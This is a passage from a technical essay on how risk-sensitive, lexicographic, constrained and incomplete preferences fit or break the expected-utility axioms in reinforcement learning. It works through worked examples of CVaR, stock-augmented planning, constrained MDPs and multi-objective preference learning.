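- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. This pair of answers violates independence, because under independence the part that both options share cannot affect which one a person prefers.

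One defence of independence is that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million. If we count that disappointment as part of the outcome, the two choices no longer have the same outcomes and the conflict with independence disappears. But if we can describe outcomes this finely, independence rules out very little. It also seems strange to build the disappointment into a machine unless it represents what the people affected would feel.

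Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice*, attacked the second assumption instead. He argued that an agent whose preferences violate independence cares about how risks combine, so it has no reason to disregard a risk once it has borne it. In his example, a mother has one treat to give to either her daughter or her son. She is indifferent about which child gets it but strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself, which violates independence. When the coin favours the daughter, the son asks for another toss, since his mother prefers tossing to choosing. She refuses because he has had his chance. Her behaviour is consistent, and nobody can charge her for switching back and forth.

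Machina's reply shows that an agent can violate independence without being exploited, but doing so makes planning harder. In Bowling and colleagues' example, suppose two robots have both just received a first reward of 1, one with certainty and the other by chance. With a penalty of 2.5, the first should now take 1 and the second should take 0, although their histories and options are identical. Machina's agent therefore has to remember the branches that did not happen and their probabilities, which the Bellman equation leaves out.

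For a variance penalty, one number can replace that memory. The variance is the smallest expected squared distance from any fixed number m, so with a penalty of c,

mean − c × variance = the maximum over m of E[X − c(X − m)²]

The agent can choose m at the start, together with its policy, and then maximise an ordinary expected utility of its total. In the two-step example, the best m is 1. After a first reward of 1, taking another 1 is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and taking 0 is worth 1, so the agent follows its plan. It must not choose m again later, since that would again give it a reason to switch.

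### Quantiles and worst cases

Quantiles and tail averages describe bad outcomes without penalising good ones. The 10% quantile is the return that the agent falls short of about 10% of the time. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return in the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. The two can disagree sharply:

| Option | Mean | 10% quantile | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
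| 5 for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10, but −20 with probability 5% | 8.5 | 10 | −5 |
| 10, but −2,000 with probability 5% | −90.5 | 10 | −995 |

A quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are, so an agent that maximises the 10% quantile accepts any disaster whose probability is 5%. CVaR, which averages over the worst cases, avoids this problem but also violates independence. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gives an example that averages over the worst half of cases. A sure 0 is preferred to an even chance of −1 or 2, because the averages are 0 and −1. Mixing each option evenly with a sure 2 changes the averages to 0 and 0.5, which reverses the preference.

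Marthe and colleagues note that no known small set of statistics lets an algorithm compute quantiles or CVaR exactly by working backwards. An algorithm can instead approximate them by storing N points of each return distribution. They show that, for a given policy, the error in CVaR grows at most with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to N. A designer can therefore estimate how risky a given policy is, but finding the best policy is harder.

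For CVaR, the trick that worked for variance works again. If G is the return and τ is the fraction of worst cases,

CVaR = the maximum over c of { −c + (1/τ) × E[min(c + G, 0)] }

For a fixed c, the expectation is the utility of an agent that cares only about falling short of the threshold −c. In the second row of the table, the best threshold is 10. The agent falls 30 short with probability 5%, so its average shortfall is 1.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 15, so the CVaR is 10 − 15 = −5. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method for MDPs in 2011. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder extended it to a wide class of utility functions. They turned each problem into an ordinary MDP whose state also includes the accumulated cost and the current discount.

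### Planning with a running total

Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the idea of a running total, which they call the *stock*. It starts at a value c₀ that the user chooses, and after each reward r it becomes

new stock = (old stock + r)/γ

Dividing by γ rescales the total to the current time step. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 that needs a return of 10 starts with a stock of −10. If it receives a reward of 1, its stock becomes (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10, so it still needs a return of 10 from then on. A reward of 1 at every step gives that return.

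Their *distributional dynamic programming* stores a whole distribution of future returns for every combination of state and stock. At each step, it chooses the action for which the distribution of stock plus future return scores best. This works under three conditions on the score:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one policy's distribution is at least as good as another's in every starting situation, it remains so when chance picks the situation.
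- Indifference to γ: multiplying both returns by γ does not reverse their order.
- Lipschitz continuity: a small change in the distribution changes the score at most in proportion. Only endless discounted tasks need this condition.

The first two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, because if either is missing, choosing the best action at each step can produce a bad policy. Whether the third is necessary is an open question, but some form of continuity seems to be. For example, suppose the score is the probability of a positive return, and the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait. Waiting one more step always looks optimal, as it did for the robot that had to water a plant once, but an agent that waits forever gets no reward.

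The first condition is a weak form of independence. CVaR itself fails it, so the agent has to fix c₀ first and then maximise the shortfall utility. Exponential utility fails the second condition when γ is below 1, for the reason given earlier. For endless discounted tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that only expected utilities satisfy both the first and third conditions. When the task has a fixed end date, the method can handle slightly more objectives, such as one that treats every nonzero chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable.

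So the method still needs independence, and mostly makes it practical to maximize the expected utility of the total. Under the same conditions, this objective reduces to an ordinary reward on states that include the stock. For example, suppose a robot's score is minus the difference between the number of apples it collects and a target of three, with no discounting. Its stock starts at −3, and the equivalent reward is 1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each additional one. If the stock starts at −2, the same agent collects two apples.

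Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea with DηN, a neural network agent that receives the stock as an additional input. In a four-by-four grid with one cell that gave a positive reward and one that gave a negative reward, a trained agent could aim for a specified return. Its returns averaged 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8. In another grid, a safe exit gave a reward of 1 and a risky one gave 3, but the cells around the risky exit gave −2 half the time. The same trained agent took the safe exit when it maximised its average return over a small fraction of worst cases, and took the risky exit more often as that fraction grew.

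Scoring the agent on its best cases made it seek risk. It took a path with a 1 in 8 chance of the highest possible return, even though that path's average return was lower than the safe path's. Seeking risk suits a search for new algorithms or proofs, where one can throw away the failures.

Errors in the estimated distributions caused some odd behaviour. In the risk-averse test, the agent sometimes rated its actions equally and moved at random. Each step without reward then made its stock more negative, until no future return could make up for it. In a test that traded speed against a limit on costs, the agent could have finished in three steps while staying within the limit of 7. It took 3.4 steps on average when the weight on exceeding the limit was 50, but 6.0 when the weight was 500, although the weight should have made little difference to an optimal agent.

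In the video game Pong, the agent had to reach a chosen discounted score instead of winning by as much as possible. It came within 0.3 on average for targets from −4 to 2, but reached only 2.26 when the target was 4, probably because it had too little experience of scores that high. It also learned from copies of its experience with different stocks filled in, which works because the game does not depend on the stock. Without these copies, the experimenters could not reproduce the result. They also had to shorten each game from thirty minutes to 25 seconds. With γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only about 0.32, and one scored after a minute by 0.07, so the agent could hardly correct its total later in the game.

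## Must every value have a price in terms of every other?

If a single expected utility covers both safety and speed, enough extra speed always makes up for a small enough increase in risk. This follows from the continuity axiom. Some goals allow no such exchange, which violates continuity. Others specify no rate of exchange, which violates completeness.

### Strict priority

Suppose a delivery robot can take a slow route that never hurts anyone, or a fast route that injures a pedestrian with probability ε. If the utilities are 10 for a fast delivery, 6 for a slow one and −1,000,000 for an injury, the routes are equally good when ε is about 1 in 250,000. A larger finite penalty lowers this break-even probability but never to zero.

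An owner who puts safety strictly first rejects the fast route for every positive ε but prefers it when ε is 0. No break-even probability exists, so continuity fails. This kind of preference is called *lexicographic* because it works like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner generalized the expected utility theorem by dropping the continuity assumption. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the result, a preference is complete, transitive and independent if and only if it can be represented by an ordered list of utilities. To compare two lotteries, the agent computes the expected value of each utility and prefers the lottery with the higher value on the first one where they differ. If continuity also holds, a single utility is enough.

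The list is guaranteed to be finite only if there are finitely many outcomes. If each additional delivery mattered infinitely more than the one before, for example, the list would be infinite. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* therefore treats the finite-dimensional case separately.

The second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, so adding any multiple of the first entry to the second leaves the ranking unchanged. The list therefore does not define a rate of exchange between injuries and speed.

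Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues get exactly two entries from an axiom they call Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of disaster is worse than every safe lottery. If continuity also holds among safe lotteries, each safe outcome has the utility (0, u) and a disaster has (−1, 0). The agent then prefers the lottery with the higher probability of safety, and compares expected utility only when those probabilities are equal.

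Memorylessness extends this to sequences of events. Suppose a step with reward r and multiplier γ comes before a continuation that is safe with probability p and has v as its second entry. The whole sequence is also safe with probability p, and its second entry is

p × r + γ × v

For example, let r = 5 and γ = 1, and suppose the continuation has a 90% chance of being safe and is worth 20 if it is. Then v = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the total is 0.9 × 5 + 18 = 22.5, which is 90% of 25. The first reward counts only if no disaster follows, because all disasters are equally bad, whatever the agent earned beforehand.

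### Planning with priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary, deterministic and best from every starting state. The proof assumes that every entry of the list is discounted. Their own safety goal is not discounted, since a disaster counts just as much if it happens later.

For that goal, the conclusion still holds if the second entry is discounted. The agent first finds the actions in each state that maximize the probability of permanent safety. Any policy that uses only these actions is as safe as possible, so the agent can choose among these policies by solving an ordinary discounted problem.

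The conclusion can fail if the undiscounted first priority is to achieve something. Suppose a robot's first priority is to water a plant at some point, and its second is to play, which it can do only until it waters the plant. Each extra day of play improves the plan, but playing forever violates the first priority, so no plan is best.

In practice, a lower priority may hardly ever matter. Like the hospital robot that accepts endless delays for the slightest reduction in risk, the agent must take the safer route even if the difference is only an estimation error. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the higher priority. But if we treat differences below 0.1 percentage points as ties, transitivity can fail:

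| Route | Probability of safety | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 99.00% | 10 |
| Y | 98.95% | 8 |
| Z | 98.90% | 6 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y on speed, but X beats Z on safety.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon, and that a scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. For instance, suppose that any two deterministic stationary policies either are equally safe or differ in their risk of disaster by at least 0.001, and that speed is worth at most 10. Then any penalty above 10,000 for a disaster puts safety first among these policies. In a new environment with smaller differences in risk, the same penalty may be too low.

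### Limits on averages

A *constrained MDP* has several reward functions. The agent maximises its expected return for one of them, while its expected return for each of the others must reach a set level:

maximise V₀(π) subject to V₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Vₙ(π) ≥ θₙ

To compare a limit on risk with penalties and strict priority for safety, suppose a robot can go around a danger zone in 30 minutes with no risk, along its edge in 20 minutes with a 1% risk, or straight through in 10 minutes with a 5% risk. Strict priority selects the route around. A limit of 1% selects the edge. A penalty between 2.5 and 10 minutes per percentage point of risk also selects the edge, while a lower penalty selects the route straight through and a higher one selects the route around. If every route had an additional unavoidable risk, a limit of zero would rule out all of them, but strict priority would still select the safest.

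Bowling and colleagues use an environment with two actions, L and R, to show that constraints can violate the vNM axioms. Taking two actions produces one of four histories:

| History | Total main reward | Total constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An option is allowed only if its expected constrained reward is at least 0. An even chance of RL or RR gives an expected main reward of 0.5 and an expected constrained reward of 0, so it is allowed. LL for certain is not allowed, so it is worse. When each option is mixed evenly with RR, the first gives a main reward of 0.25 and a constrained reward of 0.5, and the second gives 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures are allowed, so the second is now better because its main reward is higher. This reversal violates independence.

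For continuity, let the best option be the same even chance of RL or RR. The middle option is an even chance of LR or RR, which gives 0 for both rewards, and the worst option is LR. A gamble between the best and worst options breaks the constraint unless the best is certain. It is therefore worse than the middle option at every probability below 1 and better at exactly 1. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst option and call it infeasible, but by their own payoffs it satisfies the constraint, so LR has to replace it.)

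Independence fails because the constraint applies to an average, so a surplus in some runs can make up for a shortfall in others. A limit on each individual run, such as a fuel tank that holds ten litres, does not have this problem, because the agent can include the remaining fuel in its state.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that the drives of living things resemble constraints more than rewards. For example, an animal might gather food while keeping its risk within the limit needed to survive.

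### Why a constraint can require a coin toss

With a single reward function, the value of choosing at random between two actions is an average of their values, so it never exceeds the larger one. A finite discounted MDP therefore always has an optimal deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, gives an example in which no deterministic policy is optimal once a constraint is added.

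An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right with probability 0.25, and only its first step counts. On the right it has no choice, and gets a main reward of 1 and a constrained reward of 1. On the left it can stay and get 0 for both, or cross and get a main reward of 1 and a constrained reward of −1. The expected constrained reward must again be at least 0.

| Probability of crossing | Expected main reward | Expected constrained reward |
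|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Always crossing breaks the constraint, so the only deterministic policy allowed is never to cross, which wastes the surplus from the right. The best policy crosses a third of the time and earns twice as much.

The right probability of crossing depends on where the agent might have started. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should cross two thirds of the time, and if that probability is 0.5 or less, it should always cross. No stationary policy is therefore best for every starting distribution. An agent that finds itself on the left and applies the constraint from there would never cross, abandoning its plan. To keep to the plan, it has to take into account a branch that did not happen, as Machina's agent does. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the contrast with lexicographic MDPs to the axioms, since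 strict priority violates only continuity, while constraints also violate independence.

An agent with a constraint still doesn't need to remember its history, as long as the starting distribution is fixed and all rewards have the same discount factor. For any policy, we can calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A stationary policy that chooses actions in those proportions in each state has the same expected returns as the original policy. Linear programming can find the best proportions.

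Designers may still want a deterministic policy, since a car's random decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. But deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. In the proof, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home city, and γ = ½. A closed tour of N cities then has a return of 1/(1 − ½ᴺ), and no shorter or longer loop has the same return. If N is the total number of cities, a lower and an upper bound on the return can therefore force the agent to visit every city once before returning home. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

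### What penalty weights recover

A common approach is to combine the rewards into one:

combined reward = main reward + λ × constrained reward

When the agent above is on the left, crossing is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is below 1, it always crosses and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, it never crosses. If λ is exactly 1, every probability of crossing is equally good.

So λ = 1 is the right weight, and it recovers the best achievable main return, 0.5. But it does not recover the policy, because crossing a third of the time earns no more combined reward than crossing at any other rate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy does equally well, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. One can similarly adjust λ in response to the agent's policy, but then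 the reward function is no longer fixed.

λ also isn't a fixed exchange rate between safety and the main reward, because it depends on how likely the agent is to start on the left. If that probability is 0.4, the agent can always cross and still have a surplus of the constrained reward, which measures safety, so a little more of it is worth nothing. If the probability is 0.75, an extra unit of the constrained reward is worth one unit of the main reward.

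### Options that the agent cannot rank

Philosophers distinguish between incommensurable and incomparable options. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* summarises Ruth Chang's definitions. Two items are incommensurable if no common scale measures both, and incomparable if no relation such as "better than" holds between them. Strict priority makes values incommensurable without making options incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another, as a form of incommensurability, but an agent with such priorities can still rank every pair of options.

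Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, questioned whether a rational agent has to rank every pair of lotteries. He considered completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. His theory keeps a utility function that always gives a preferred lottery a higher expected utility, but a lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without the agent preferring it. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the theorems was false as stated, though it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference or under a stronger continuity condition.

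Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, extends the approach to agents that also lack precise probabilities.

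For example, suppose a robot scores plans for speed and for care:

- A: 8 for speed, 2 for care
- A+: 8.5 for speed, 2.5 for care
- B: 2 for speed, 8 for care

A+ is better than A, but B is unranked against both. This is different from indifference, because if A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B.

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang applies this kind of argument to careers in accounting and skydiving. If neither career is better, a slightly improved version of one may still not be better than the other, so the two are not equally good. Chang concludes that besides better, worse and equally good there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Bowling and colleagues cite a later chapter by Chang on the incomparability of justice and mercy, but in the doctoral thesis *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang argued that nothing of value is incomparable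 with anything else. Whether two options are incomparable or on a par makes little difference to the completeness axiom, because both cases violate it.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that completeness also fails for living things, because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank. But this doesn't show that an individual organism's preferences are incomplete. They also describe survival as a minimal criterion to satisfy, and a pass-or-fail criterion ranks every pair of outcomes, though with many ties.

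Incomplete preferences make it harder to act consistently. A robot that has A+ may trade it for B, since neither is better, and then trade B for A, which is worse than A+. The robot can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse, or by choosing a whole plan in advance and keeping to it.

Planning also takes more work, because the agent may have to store many unranked continuations for each state instead of one best value. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the agent gives a payoff to one of two people, and that the payoff starts at 1 and doubles each step. The 1,048,576 possible plans each split the same total differently, so no plan is better for one person without being worse for the other. Harsanyi's theorem would reduce the two utilities to a weighted sum only if the combined preference were complete.

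### What a vector of rewards can express

A *vector reward* gives the agent several numbers at each step. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) sets a minimum for each return and counts a policy as acceptable if it reaches them all. Miura proves that a vector reward with such minimums can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy has the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair as an unacceptable one.

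This covers the owner of two shops who wants them to sell different fruit. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that stocking pears earns a first reward of 1 and a second reward of −1. The first return is then 0 if the robot stocks pears in neither shop, about 5 if it stocks them in only one, and 10 if it stocks them in both. The second return is the negative of the first, so Miura's minimums of 2 and −8 require the first return to be between 2 and 8. Only the two acceptable policies meet this requirement.

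The proof is geometric. If we plot how often each policy takes each action in each state, every deterministic policy is at a corner of the set of possibilities. Setting a minimum on one reward can cut off a corner, so we never need more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. But there can be a trillion unacceptable policies, and Miura does not give an algorithm for finding the rewards.

Randomised policies are a problem for this method. A robot that tosses a coin at every visit has an expected first return of 5, so it satisfies both minimums, although the two shops often end up with the same fruit. The method even allows a robot to toss a coin once and then stock the same fruit in both shops forever. Miura notes that tasks of this kind can be seen as violating independence. The scalar reward on states that include the last fruit works better here because it gives the coin-tossing robot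 a lower return.

Miura's method also sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable without ranking them further. Skalse and Abate, who study rankings of policies, treat constrained MDPs as a special case of multi-objective problems.

### Learning from comparisons that people decline to make

People who compare two pieces of behaviour for a learning agent sometimes cannot say which is better. Researchers commonly discard these answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead let people choose among four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The agent tries to infer several utilities from the labels.

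The model gives each label a score, and a higher score makes the label more likely. The scores for "better" and "worse" depend on the sum of the differences in utility, and the score for "incomparable" depends on how unequal these differences are. With two utilities and one choice of the model's constants (1 for sensitivity to conflict, 0.5 for equivalence and 0 for incomparability), the probabilities are:

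| Lead of the first option (speed, care) | First is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 4, −4 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 8, 1 | 39% | 0.7% | 61% |

The last row shows a weakness of the model. The first option is better in both respects, but the most likely label is "incomparable" because the option's advantage is much larger in one respect than in the other.

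Learning is also harder than with a single utility. "Incomparable" should be likely when either option is much faster and less careful than the other. Halfway between those two cases, where the options are the same, it should be less likely than "equivalent". Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require has a convex loss function, meaning one with no separate valleys where learning can get stuck. Their bound on the learning error also includes a term that does not vanish as data grows.

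The method assumes that the number of utilities is known and that people use the fourth label because their values conflict, not because the question is unclear. Even if it works perfectly, it gives the agent a set of policies that no other policy beats in every respect, and someone still has to choose one.

### Does acting set a price?

Defenders of scalar objectives can point out that an agent has to choose, since even staying still has consequences. If it takes a faster route with a slightly higher risk, it has traded safety for speed, although its designer may call the two incomparable. People who say that safety comes first make similar trades when they accept the risk of driving to the cinema. It may then be better to choose the rate of exchange openly than to leave it to chance.

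A single objective also has practical advantages. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* interprets Sutton's hypothesis partly as advice to focus on single-objective problems to make faster progress.

We can infer very little about the rate of exchange from a single choice. Suppose the robot maximises a weighted average of speed and care, and chooses plan A, which scores 8 for speed and 2 for care, over plan B, which scores 2 and 8. Its weight on speed must then be at least 0.5. That doesn't determine how it would rank A against plan C, which scores 5 for speed and 6 for care. It would prefer A if the weight is above 4/7 (about 0.57) and C if the weight is between 0.5 and 4/7.

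If the robot used a single weight, further choices would narrow the range of possible values. But a robot with incomplete preferences might choose A over B one day and B over A+ another, since neither choice goes against its ranking. The first choice requires a weight of at least 0.5 and the second a weight of at most 0.46, so no single weight explains both. The robot might also have chosen by tossing a coin or following a default, in which case its action does not show that it considered one plan better.

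The difference matters when the robot can consult its owner. If the owner has only said that speed deserves a weight of at least 0.5, the robot can choose A+ over B by itself and ask the owner to choose between A and C. If its designer had fixed the weight at 0.7, it would choose A over C without asking.
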